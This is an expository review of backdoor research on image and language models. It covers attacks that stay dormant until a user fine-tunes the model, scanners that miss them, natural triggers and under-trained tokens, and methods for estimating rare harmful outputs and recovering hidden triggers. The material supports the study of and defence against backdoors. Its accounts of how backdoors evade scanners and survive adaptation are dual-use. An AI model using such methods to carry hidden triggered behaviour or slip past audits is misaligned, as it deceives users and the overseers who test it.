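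The attacker has to guess the user's task fairly well. When Yang and colleagues prepared the smaller ResNet-18 with a different set of everyday photographs, the attack still succeeded on 97.6% of triggered images. With faces instead, it succeeded on 79.3%, but the network classified 11.5% of clean images correctly, little better than guessing among ten classes. The attack also assumes that the user follows the provider's instructions for matching the network's old classes to the new ones.

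Six defences did poorly against the CIFAR-10 attacks. Two scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, flagged none of the six poisoned models. A third, MNTD, flagged both versions of BiT-M-RN50 but mostly missed the four ResNets. Of the three backdoor-removal methods, one left the attack largely intact, and another failed to stop it and severely reduced accuracy. The third, CLP, stopped the attack but cut accuracy on the new task from 77.5% to 52.1%.

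Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the scanners' clean results to the backdoor being dormant during the scan, and Yang and colleagues give a similar explanation. Dormancy can't be the whole reason, because the researchers ran the three scanners on networks already adapted with a trained prompt, and the scanners still missed most of the backdoors. Help Net Security also reports that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

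### A hidden backdoor that survives full fine-tuning

Fine-tuning every layer worked as a defence in 2019 but is no longer reliable. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed for users who do this. The attacker trains an image network on both the backdoor and the task the user is likely to want, then suppresses the network's response to the trigger before release. Clean fine-tuning later revives that response. Further training also revived the Llama backdoors, but nobody had designed those to return.

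In one experiment, the user adapted a ResNet-50 to sort aerial photographs into 45 classes, and the attack's target class was "parking lot". The attack success rate rose from 0.01% at release to 87% after full fine-tuning. The released network's accuracy on these photographs was only 2%, about the same as guessing, so a tester had no working aerial classifier to examine until after fine-tuning, when accuracy was 93%.

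Jin and colleagues tested earlier attacks with the same fine-tuning. Afterwards, Yao and colleagues' method had an attack success rate of 2.3%, as their own defence experiment would suggest, and an image version of Gloaguen and colleagues' method had a rate of 22.4%. Gloaguen and colleagues developed their method for language models, so the image result is little evidence of how it would compare on its original task.

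A backdoor seems more likely to survive fine-tuning if the network learns the ordinary task alongside it. Networks that were more accurate on aerial photographs when the attacker planted the backdoor tended to have a higher attack success rate after the user's fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). Jin and colleagues suggest that the backdoor then relies on the same features as the ordinary task, which clean training is unlikely to change much. But the correlation was negative in another attack they tested, so accuracy on the user's task does not by itself ensure that the backdoor survives.

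The attack also worked when the attacker and the user had different collections of aerial photographs. Its success rate was 87% for ResNet-50, 49% for the image encoder CLIP and 40% for another encoder, DINOv2, under a stricter measure that counts only images whose label changes to the target when the trigger is added. The attack failed when the attacker prepared a network for photographed house numbers and the user fine-tuned it on handwritten digits. The rate under the same measure was then 0.04%, although the labels were the same ten digits and accuracy was over 99%.

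Scanning after adaptation gave mixed results. Neural Cleanse flagged one of five fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks but identified the wrong classes, and DECREE, another scanner, flagged none. CLIP-Inspector, which was built for CLIP, detected all five backdoored CLIP models. Its repair reduced the attack success rate to 2.15% and left clean accuracy at 95%. Other removal methods often helped only temporarily. MIMIC, for example, lowered the rate below 4%, but in one set of networks the rate rose again to 47% after further clean fine-tuning.

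### Influence stored in the optimiser

Later training can also release an influence that nobody planted as a backdoor. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026) examines the first moment, the running average of recent gradients that optimisers such as Adam use at each step. This average can carry the effect of earlier training data after that data is gone.

Xu trained small language models on numbers written by a model with a preference for owls, and trained matched models on numbers from a neutral one. Xu copied only the optimizer's first moment (its running average of gradients) from an owl run into a neutral run. This left the neutral model's weights and outputs unchanged, so no test of the model at that point could have found a difference. During further training on data from neither source, differences in its weights and internal activity appeared and grew. Reproducing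 the full effect on behaviour required copying the weights as well.

Later training also determined whether the same stored influence weakened the model's preference for the trait, left it almost unchanged or strengthened it. Xu continued training from the same complete training states with three deliberately different kinds of update, and measured how strongly the model favoured the trait over an alternative. Compared with matched neutral runs, the average effects on Qwen2.5-0.5B were −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658 on a logarithmic scale.

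Unlike a planted backdoor, the stored influence had no input trigger and no fixed effect. The optimiser's first moment is separate from the weights, so a user who downloads only the weights and starts a new optimiser does not inherit it. It matters more to developers who resume training from a saved optimiser state. The language models had at most 1.1 billion parameters, and the traits were harmless preferences, so it is still unknown whether a dangerous behaviour could carry over this way.

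### Testing the adapted model

A clean scan of a base model is weak evidence about the safety of a model adapted from it, so the user has to repeat the tests after adaptation, on the version that will run. Li and colleagues describe attacks in which quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory, activates the harmful behaviour, so a test run before quantisation can also miss it.

A model that passes a test after one fine-tuning can fail after another. Gloaguen and colleagues' advertising model would have passed after fine-tuning on general instructions and failed after fine-tuning on biomedical questions. They recommend testing after fine-tuning, and note that users can check early because the behaviour appears within a few hundred steps. This check works well if the behaviour needs no trigger, but otherwise the tester still has to find the trigger, and the scanners have a poor record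 on adapted image networks.

The attacks also differ in the kinds of adaptation they withstand.

| Study | Adaptation that completed the attack | Adaptation that weakened or stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | training the last one or two layers | training earlier layers as well |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | training all weights with default settings; DPO and distillation, less often | LoRA, other learning rates and other optimisers |
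| Yang and colleagues | learned borders and patches on images, with frozen weights | prompt learning after CLP, with a large loss of accuracy |
| Jin and colleagues | training all weights; LoRA in a single run | training on data too unlike the attacker's |

Jin and colleagues used a small ResNet-18 for their LoRA run, which ended with an attack success rate of 55%. They did not test prompt tuning or distillation. Yang and colleagues did not test what happens when users fine-tune the network's weights. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning to complete a backdoor.

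## Rare failures that nobody planted, and how to estimate their frequency

Ordinary training can also produce failures that appear only on rare inputs. The more useful measure of such a failure is how often it will occur in use, because no attacker chose a trigger whose success rate a developer could test. Several methods try to estimate this frequency even when the failure is too rare to show up in ordinary tests.

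### Triggers in normally trained classifiers

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 untampered models from the internet, mostly image classifiers, for natural backdoors. A natural backdoor is a fixed change to the input that makes the model choose a particular wrong class for most inputs, although a person would still recognise each one. The researchers found 315, with at least one in every model.

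One way to find a trigger is to start with an arbitrary change to the input and adjust it by gradient descent to lower two losses. The first is low when the model gives the chosen wrong class, and the second rises steeply once the change exceeds a size limit. In VGG16, a standard image classifier, this method found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that sent 93.8% of 50,000 validation images to one class. The patch covered 0.9% of the image, while the trigger in a deliberately poisoned model used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a model that judges film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" could flip the verdict on 90% of test reviews. A reviewer could cause this failure by accident by mentioning the website Rotten Tomatoes.

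The count of 315 depends on how large a change the researchers allow and on what they accept as one trigger. Some triggers come from a small network that computes a different patch for each image, and these are hard to distinguish from ordinary adversarial attacks. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the weaknesses, partly because they look for fewer kinds of trigger.

Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and to a lesser extent to the model's architecture and training procedure. Retraining on the triggers they had found removed the backdoors and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. Because this retraining used the known triggers, the result doesn't show whether natural backdoors survive fine-tuning on clean data.

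### Tokens the model hardly saw

Language models can also invent things or produce garbled text when the input contains a token that rarely or never appeared in their training data. Such tokens can enter the vocabulary because developers often prepare the tokenizer, the separate program that splits text into tokens, with different data from the model's training data. A well-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and some later models.

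In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed an automatic search for under-trained tokens. Every token has an input embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. In many models, training shrinks the embeddings of unused tokens towards zero, so a very small embedding suggests that a token is under-trained. In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, the search instead looks for tokens whose embeddings resemble those of known unused tokens. Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and prompted the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

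Every model tested had under-trained tokens, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The number depended heavily on how well the tokenizer's training data matched the model's. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer was built from the model's own training data, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens, while OLMo, which reused that tokenizer with other data, had 178. A single document can be enough to create them. The programming model StarCoder2 got several from one file that repeated a very long variable name.

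Land and Bartolo could compare their results for OLMo with its public training data, and their measures closely tracked how often each token appeared in training. They also checked the entire vocabulary and confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which the quick search had already found. An exhaustive check is possible here because each trigger is one token, whereas planted triggers can combine several.

The evidence that the weakness survives fine-tuning is indirect, because they did not follow a model through it. A chat version of Qwen1.5 still had 2,047 confirmed tokens after fine-tuning. Two of the examples they list for Mistral 7B also appear in their list for Rakuten 7B, a Japanese model that Rakuten built by further pre-training a Mistral model. The weakness should also persist because a token's input embedding receives no gradient if the token is absent from the fine-tuning data, so training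 cannot correct it directly. Models that share their input and output embeddings are a partial exception, because every prediction affects all the output embeddings.

### Inherited weaknesses and triggers nobody wrote

A fine-tuned model can inherit its base model's sensitivity to adversarial examples. Anyone can download a public base model and compute a small change to an image that makes the model's early layers represent it almost as they would a different image. Like the planted backdoors in image networks, this weakness persists if the developer leaves those layers unchanged. If the developer trains all the weights, only testing the fine-tuned model can show whether the weakness remains.

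Test accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of weakness. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) deliberately altered one layer of a network that reads house numbers. Its test accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median size of the input change needed to fool it fell from 1.5 to 0.067.

A model can also form a trigger by generalising from examples that never contained it. Betley and colleagues called this an inductive backdoor in December 2025. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in that film. They chose the training data to produce this effect, but a developer's data might do so by accident. The experiment does not show whether such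 a trigger survives further training.

Nobody planted the habit of following wrong hints that He and colleagues found in the unmodified GPT-OSS-20B. They measured the effects of later training on a version they had taught to cheat, so their results don't show how long the original habit would last.

### What zero failures in a test can show

If a failure has probability $p$ on each independent test, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ tests is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a failure with probability one in a million, 10,000 tests give

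$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01.$$

Suppose a model fails on one in a million queries. A tester who tries 10,000 random queries has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, yet about 1,000 failures would occur in a billion queries. Even a million test queries, which would produce one failure on average, would show none about 37% of the time.

The same formula shows how much a clean test can rule out. For 95% confidence, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a run of $n$ tests without a failure would have only a 5% chance of happening:

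$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per billion queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | 1 |

The bound holds only if the tests are independent random draws from the queries the model will receive. If users later ask different questions, or ask them in another language, the bound no longer applies. It is no help against someone who knows a trigger, because that person can cause the failure on every query.

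### Importance sampling

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate a failure rate that is too low to measure by sampling. The tester specifies a distribution of inputs and a precise definition of failure, then must estimate the probability that a random input causes the failure, with far too few model runs for it to appear by chance.

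Importance sampling draws inputs from a second distribution in which the failure is more common, then corrects for having done so. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of input $x$ under the real distribution and $q(x)$ for its probability under the substitute. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the model fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[f(x)=1] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\right].$$

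A failure counts for less than one if the substitute distribution $q$ makes that input more likely than it really is. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ gives some probability to every input on which the model can fail.

Suppose that inputs consist of three words, each of which is "ledger" with probability 1/100, and that the model fails only if all three are. The true failure rate is one in a million. A tester now draws inputs in which each word is "ledger" with probability 1/2, so all three match in one draw out of eight. Among 1,000 draws, about 125 produce the failure. Each has a weight of $10^{-6}/(1/8) = 8\times10^{-6}$, which gives

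$$\frac{125 \times 8\times10^{-6}}{1{,}000} = 10^{-6}.$$

The typical error of this estimate is about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need around 140 million draws to be as accurate. But the tester had to know which word to make more common. If the distribution had favoured some other word, all 1,000 draws would probably have missed the failure, and the estimate would have been zero.

Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to decide which inputs to favour. They defined each failure as the model producing a particular output token, and the gradient shows roughly how replacing an input token would change that output's score. Their first method considers each input position separately and raises the probability of tokens expected to increase the score. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and preferring replacements that increase the score. It can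 therefore find combinations of tokens, such as two that make the output likely only when they occur together.

### Activation extrapolation

Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example where such inputs can't be found in practice. A hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. Finding an input that produces one particular 256-bit string is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that string is easy to estimate, because treating the output as random gives about $2^{-256}$.

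Activation extrapolation tries to estimate how often a neural network will produce a rare failure. The tester runs ordinary inputs, records the model's internal activity, fits a simple distribution to it and calculates how often that distribution would produce the failure.

The main version splits the activity just before the output layer into two parts and assumes that they vary independently. Suppose three inputs give the pairs (6, 1), (2, 5) and (1, 2), and the model fails when the two numbers add up to more than 10. The model doesn't fail on any of these inputs. But if the parts are independent, any first number could occur with any second number, and one of the nine combinations, 6 and 5, adds up to 11. The estimated failure rate is therefore 1/9. With 65,536 inputs, the method can examine about 4.3 billion combinations without running the model again. If a high first number never occurs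 with a high second one in practice, the estimate is wrong however many inputs the tester uses.

### Why importance sampling won

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on small language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of artificial input, including strings of English words and fragments of computer code, with each token drawn independently. For each kind of input and each model, they usually chose 256 output tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They obtained those probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, then limited each method to roughly 65,536 runs.

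They scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ with the loss $p/\hat p - \ln(p/\hat p) - 1$, which is zero when the estimate is exact. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4 and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, so the loss penalizes underestimates more heavily. The table gives the average loss over the eight kinds of input.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
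|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation from a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation from two independent parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best for every model size. The random-walk version did better than the simpler one in the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. Extrapolation did worse because it assumes independence. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its score improved but levelled off at a worse value than importance sampling's.

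The task also suited importance sampling, because the gradient of one output score is an unusually good guide to the inputs that raise it. A harmful action with many steps has no such simple score. Before scoring, the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew, and the losses were still well above zero. A developer estimating one unknown failure would not have those probabilities and might do worse.

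ARC still prefers extrapolation in the long term because it doesn't require anyone to find a failing input. Developers could also train a model to lower the estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this would mean finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers can already do.

### Rare answers to a known question

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can give a harmless answer to the same prompt thousands of times and then give a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 313 plainly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random answers per request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. The corresponding shares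 for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Another language model judged which answers were harmful. At this scale, even if it wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of safe requests would get at least one flag. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, so the larger percentages may overstate the problem.

The researchers reduced the number of samples needed by using importance sampling over answers instead of inputs. They sampled from a less safe substitute, made by adding a vector to the model's internal activity that pushes it away from refusing. They then weighted each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the substitute's. The substitute has to stay fairly close to the original, or a few answers with huge weights dominate the result. They therefore blended the two models, or let the less safe one write only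 the beginning of an answer. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer.

The reference figures are themselves rough for the rarest answers. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

Small changes in wording had a large effect on the results. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. The estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst paraphrase of that question. A low rate for one prompt is therefore little evidence that the rate will be low when the same question is worded differently.

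In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a method that physicists developed for rare molecular events. It starts from a complete answer, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours more extreme answers. Repeating these steps gradually produces rarer answers. By combining runs that favour extreme answers to different degrees, the researchers can calculate how likely such answers are when the model is sampled normally.

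The researchers tested the method on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and mostly used one opening about a rhinoceros. They looked for rare outputs that a standard readability formula rates as very difficult. The method found outputs orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling could find with a similar number of generated tokens. Many consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times, a failure the researchers had not specified in advance. Doubling the length of the runs still changed some frequency estimates for the rarest outputs by nearly 100%, so only their order of magnitude is reliable.

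Readability changes gradually, so the method can measure whether an answer is getting closer to the extreme. But many safety failures are all-or-nothing. For these, Dorman and colleagues note, a tester would need a substitute measure that varies smoothly and correlates with the failure. The basic method needs only the model's answers, so outsiders could apply it without seeing the model's weights.

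### Forecasting the worst query

A released model receives many more kinds of query than a tester can examine, and the worst of them may matter more than the average. Suppose that a fraction $F(\tau)$ of queries have a failure probability of at most $\tau$. If users send $n$ independent queries, the chance that at least one of them exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

If one query in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10%, the chance that 5,000 queries include at least one such query is $1-0.999^{5{,}000}$, or about 99%.

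A tester's sample may contain no query as bad as the worst one users will send. Jones and colleagues addressed this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the largest values in a sample to predict the larger values a bigger sample would contain.

In a simplified example, 100 of 1,000 test queries have a failure probability above $10^{-8}$, ten are above $10^{-6}$ and one is above $10^{-4}$. The threshold rises a hundredfold each time the number of queries above it falls tenfold. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a failure probability of about $10^{-2}$. The pattern can't continue forever, because a probability can't exceed 1, and the forecast depends on how far the tester extends the pattern.

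Jones and colleagues applied their method to versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 and extrapolated from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones's team found that measuring each query's failure probability directly took too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful answer they had written. A model that gives harmful answers in different wording could therefore look safer than it is.

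Angell and colleagues replaced that figure with their own estimates for each query. They put 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases in a test set and used it to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But they describe a random split, and with 25 paraphrases per request, almost every request would appear in both sets. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the worst cases among new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting them for new requests.

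### Extrapolating from a weakened model

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), estimate how often a rare failure occurs from a version of the model in which it is common. They used Qwen 3 4B and a copy that lacks the internal direction associated with refusing. They mixed the two models' output scores at every token to create a series of models ranging from the weakened copy ($\alpha=0$) to the original ($\alpha=1$).

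They found that once the rate of harmful answers was below about 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ increased. Suppose that a mixture with $\alpha=0.5$ gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and one with $\alpha=0.7$ does so 1% of the time. The rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in $\alpha$, so a tester can estimate a rate of about 0.03% for the original model ($\alpha=1$) without ever seeing it fail.

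To test the method, Pernice and Aranguri took harmful prompts with which the original model never complied in 100 attempts. They used the method to separate the prompts with which it complied at least once in 100,000 attempts from the rest. The method needed up to 30 times fewer attempts than ordinary sampling to separate the two groups equally well. This test measures how well the method ranks prompts by risk, not how accurately it estimates rates.

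Pernice and Aranguri also report that extrapolation beat importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling drew its answers directly from the weakened copy. Angell and colleagues had tuned their substitute to stay close to the original model, which reduced the error, so the comparison doesn't show that extrapolation beats the tuned method. Pernice and Aranguri observed the straight line in one pair of models and say it may not hold elsewhere. Their results may also be biased at the low end, because the procedure stops adding points when a mixture produces no harmful answers, and with 100 attempts a true rate of 0.5% is measured as either zero or at least 1%.

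### A planted trigger outside the sample

Most of these methods would miss a planted trigger that is absent from the inputs they examine. Angell and colleagues and Dorman and colleagues both estimate how likely a behaviour is in the answers to particular prompts. If a prompt doesn't contain the trigger, the true probability of the target behaviour may be practically zero, so even a perfect estimate wouldn't reveal the backdoor. Paraphrasing the prompt could help if one of the paraphrases happened to activate the backdoor. For example, a longer paraphrase might activate a backdoor triggered by prompt length.

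Jones and colleagues' forecast assumes that the worst ordinary queries can be used to predict still worse ones. A backdoor breaks that assumption because the probability of failure jumps from almost zero to almost one when the trigger appears, and a sample without the trigger contains no sign of the jump. Weakening the model's refusals doesn't help either, because the backdoor in the weakened copy still needs the trigger. The rate of the target behaviour could therefore stay at zero in the original model, the weakened copy and every model between them.

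The random walk of Wu and Hilton has a better chance because it searches for inputs instead of relying on them to appear by chance. Many backdoors respond weakly to parts of their trigger, such as the word "seriously" in "tell me seriously", and each partial response could guide the walk closer to the full trigger. The walk gets much less guidance from a backdoor that activates only when every part is present. The tester also has to specify the target behaviour in advance. Activation extrapolation needs no triggered input, but it fits a distribution to the model's activity on ordinary inputs, so it can't extrapolate to a backdoor that leaves no trace there.

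ARC proposes a distribution that gives every possible input at least a tiny probability, so that it covers every trigger. Detecting a backdoor then requires a very precise estimate of the failure rate. If tokens are drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000, a particular three-token trigger appears at a given position about once in $10^{14}$ inputs. If the model also fails by accident once in a billion inputs, the backdoor raises the total failure rate by only about one part in 100,000. Wu and Hilton therefore say that failure would have to be defined so strictly that the model could never meet the definition by accident.

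## Finding a vulnerability by searching for its trigger

A tester can't realistically find an unknown trigger by trying phrases at random. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows

$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25\times10^{14}$$

three-token strings, and trying 1,000 of them per second would take almost 4,000 years. Backdoors usually respond to near variants of their trigger, but this doesn't help enough. If 20 different tokens worked in each of the three positions, 8,000 strings would activate the backdoor, and a random search would still take about six months on average.

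The search becomes practical if some measurement improves as a guess gets closer to the trigger. Suppose each correct token raised the probability of the target behaviour a little, even if the other two were wrong. The tester could then find the tokens one at a time in at most 150,000 tests, or two and a half minutes. Search methods differ mainly in which measurement they use.

In some models, part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, which gives a search a strong signal. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and measured how often each subset activated the backdoor. In the small model Gemma-3-270M, a single token worked about half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, three or more tokens often activated the backdoor, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear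 pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

### Neural Cleanse

Images are easier to search than text because pixel values can change gradually. A tester can therefore use gradient descent to refine an arbitrary pattern into a trigger, a method called trigger inversion. Tao and colleagues used it to find natural backdoors.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned trigger inversion into a test for backdoored image classifiers. To make a clean classifier label images of every kind "stop sign", a single pattern has to cover a large part of each image. If the classifier has a backdoor for that class, a pattern no larger than the trigger is enough. The tester looks for the smallest such pattern for each class and checks whether one is abnormally small.

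For a target class $y_t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t,\; f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean images $x$. Here $f$ is the classifier, $\Delta$ is a pattern of colours, and the mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The loss $\ell$ is low when the classifier chooses $y_t$. The second term penalises the size of the mask, $|m|$, which is the sum of its values and roughly equals the number of pixels replaced. The method adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the images.

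This gives one size $s$ per class. Wang and colleagues compare the sizes with an anomaly index,

$$\text{index} = \frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their own median. It is less sensitive to a single extreme value than the standard deviation, and the factor 1.4826 makes the two equal for a bell curve. The test flags a class if its size is below the median and its index is above 2.

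Suppose the sizes for ten classes are 12, 60, 65, 70, 74, 76, 80, 85, 90 and 96 pixels. The median is 75. The sorted distances from it are 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 15, 21 and 63, so the MAD is 10. The first class has an index of 63/14.826, or about 4.2, and the test flags it. The class with the next smallest size, 60 pixels, has an index of 1.0.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces, and on a clean counterpart of each. The highest index was above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one. The reconstructed patterns worked on at least 97.5% of images but did not always resemble the attacker's trigger. For the digits, the method found about 12 of the trigger's 16 pixels in the correct corner. In a face recogniser that another team had backdoored, the trigger covered about 3,500 pixels, but the method found a working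 pattern of about 311 pixels in a different part of the image.

The search takes longer when there are more classes. For a face recogniser that distinguishes 1,283 people, it took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping the search early for all classes except the most suspicious ones and a random sample of the others.

### When size is misleading

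A larger trigger makes the backdoored class look more like the others. If the trigger in the ten-class example had size 50 instead of 12, the class's index would be only 1.7 and the test would miss it. Wang and colleagues found that detection failed on traffic signs once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. In the large face recogniser, they could still detect triggers that covered 39% of the image, because its clean classes needed much larger patterns.

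The test also depends on most classes being clean. If half the classes in the example had a size of 12, the median would fall to 44 and the index of those classes to 0.7. With 43 kinds of traffic sign, the test became unreliable when more than eight had backdoors, although the search still reconstructed the triggers correctly. To find a trigger that works only on images of one class, the tester has to search every pair of source and target classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes unless the tester can rule out many pairs at once.

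*Neural Cleanse* describes the trigger as replaced pixels, but instead of adding a small patch, an attacker can warp the whole image slightly. For such triggers, *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) found that the required change was small for both clean and backdoored pairs of classes, so its size could not distinguish them.

A small pattern can also have an innocent explanation. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search reconstructed a trigger that looked like an airplane, so the model naturally predicted "airplane". Tao and colleagues' natural backdoors raise a similar problem. A reconstructed trigger shows that the model has a weakness, but not that someone planted it. *Pick your Poison* also reports that the search can get stuck and miss even the simple patches it was designed to find.

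The threshold of 2 causes further false alarms. If clean classes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of them, or about 29 of 1,283, would fall that far below the median by chance. Wang and colleagues flagged the correct class and 23 others in their backdoored face recogniser. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) also found that the threshold sometimes produced very high false-positive rates. A pass can also be misleading. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes models that pass the test before quantisation and mostly fail it afterwards.

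### Why the method does not carry over to text

A gradient step can land between two tokens, where no real token exists, and substituting the nearest one can lose the effect. Ordinary words can also push a classifier toward an answer for legitimate reasons. For example, "magnificent" makes a positive verdict more likely even without a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) recommends excluding such words from the search.

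Models that generate text pose a more serious difficulty, because the tester has no short list of classes to try. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a backdoor that makes a model praise a politician in a seven-token sentence. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^7$ (about $3\times10^{31}$) possible sentences of that length, and the tester would have to search for a trigger for each one.

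Shen and colleagues tried to avoid this by searching for the trigger and the target together. They looked for a phrase that made a model give the same answer to different prompts, and fixed one more token of the answer in each phase of the search. They applied four existing search methods to a LLaMA2-7B model with a known backdoor. The loss fluctuated, often when a new phase began, and ended at around 4.5 for all four methods, while the true trigger and target would have given a loss of 0.1. Each new token of the answer adds a condition the trigger has to meet, and a change that helps with one condition can undo progress on the others.

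### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft get the model to repeat its training data, so they don't have to search the whole vocabulary for the trigger. Their four-step scanner, published in February 2026, runs the model on chosen inputs but doesn't need gradients or further training.

In the first step, the tester gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then writes a likely message, often one it has memorised from fine-tuning. The tester repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models repeated poisoned examples more often and more accurately than clean ones. The trigger appeared in 54% of outputs from Phi-4-mini and 95% of those from a larger reasoning model.

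The second step reduces this text to a list of suspicious fragments. The method groups similar outputs, finds short character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It keeps only the strings from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

The third step cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and places each candidate $x$ before a few ordinary prompts $p$. Its score is

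$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts, $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are chosen weights, and a low score is suspicious. The three terms measure different effects of a trigger:

- $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures attention, the weights that determine how much the model uses each earlier token when it processes a later one. In backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt gave little attention to those of the trigger, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.
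- $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the entropy, or randomness, of the model's next tokens. If 1,000 continuations are equally likely, the entropy is 6.9, and if the trigger makes one continuation certain, it falls to zero. Extra penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a candidate that lowers the average probability of each normal token from 50% to 0.001% lowers this term from about −0.06 to −1.06.

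According to Microsoft's blog post, the score is based on three signatures of a backdoor, including the model's response to near variants of the trigger, but the paper's formula has no term for these variants. They matter because the search can succeed with only part of the trigger, such as the first half of the word DEPLOYMENT.

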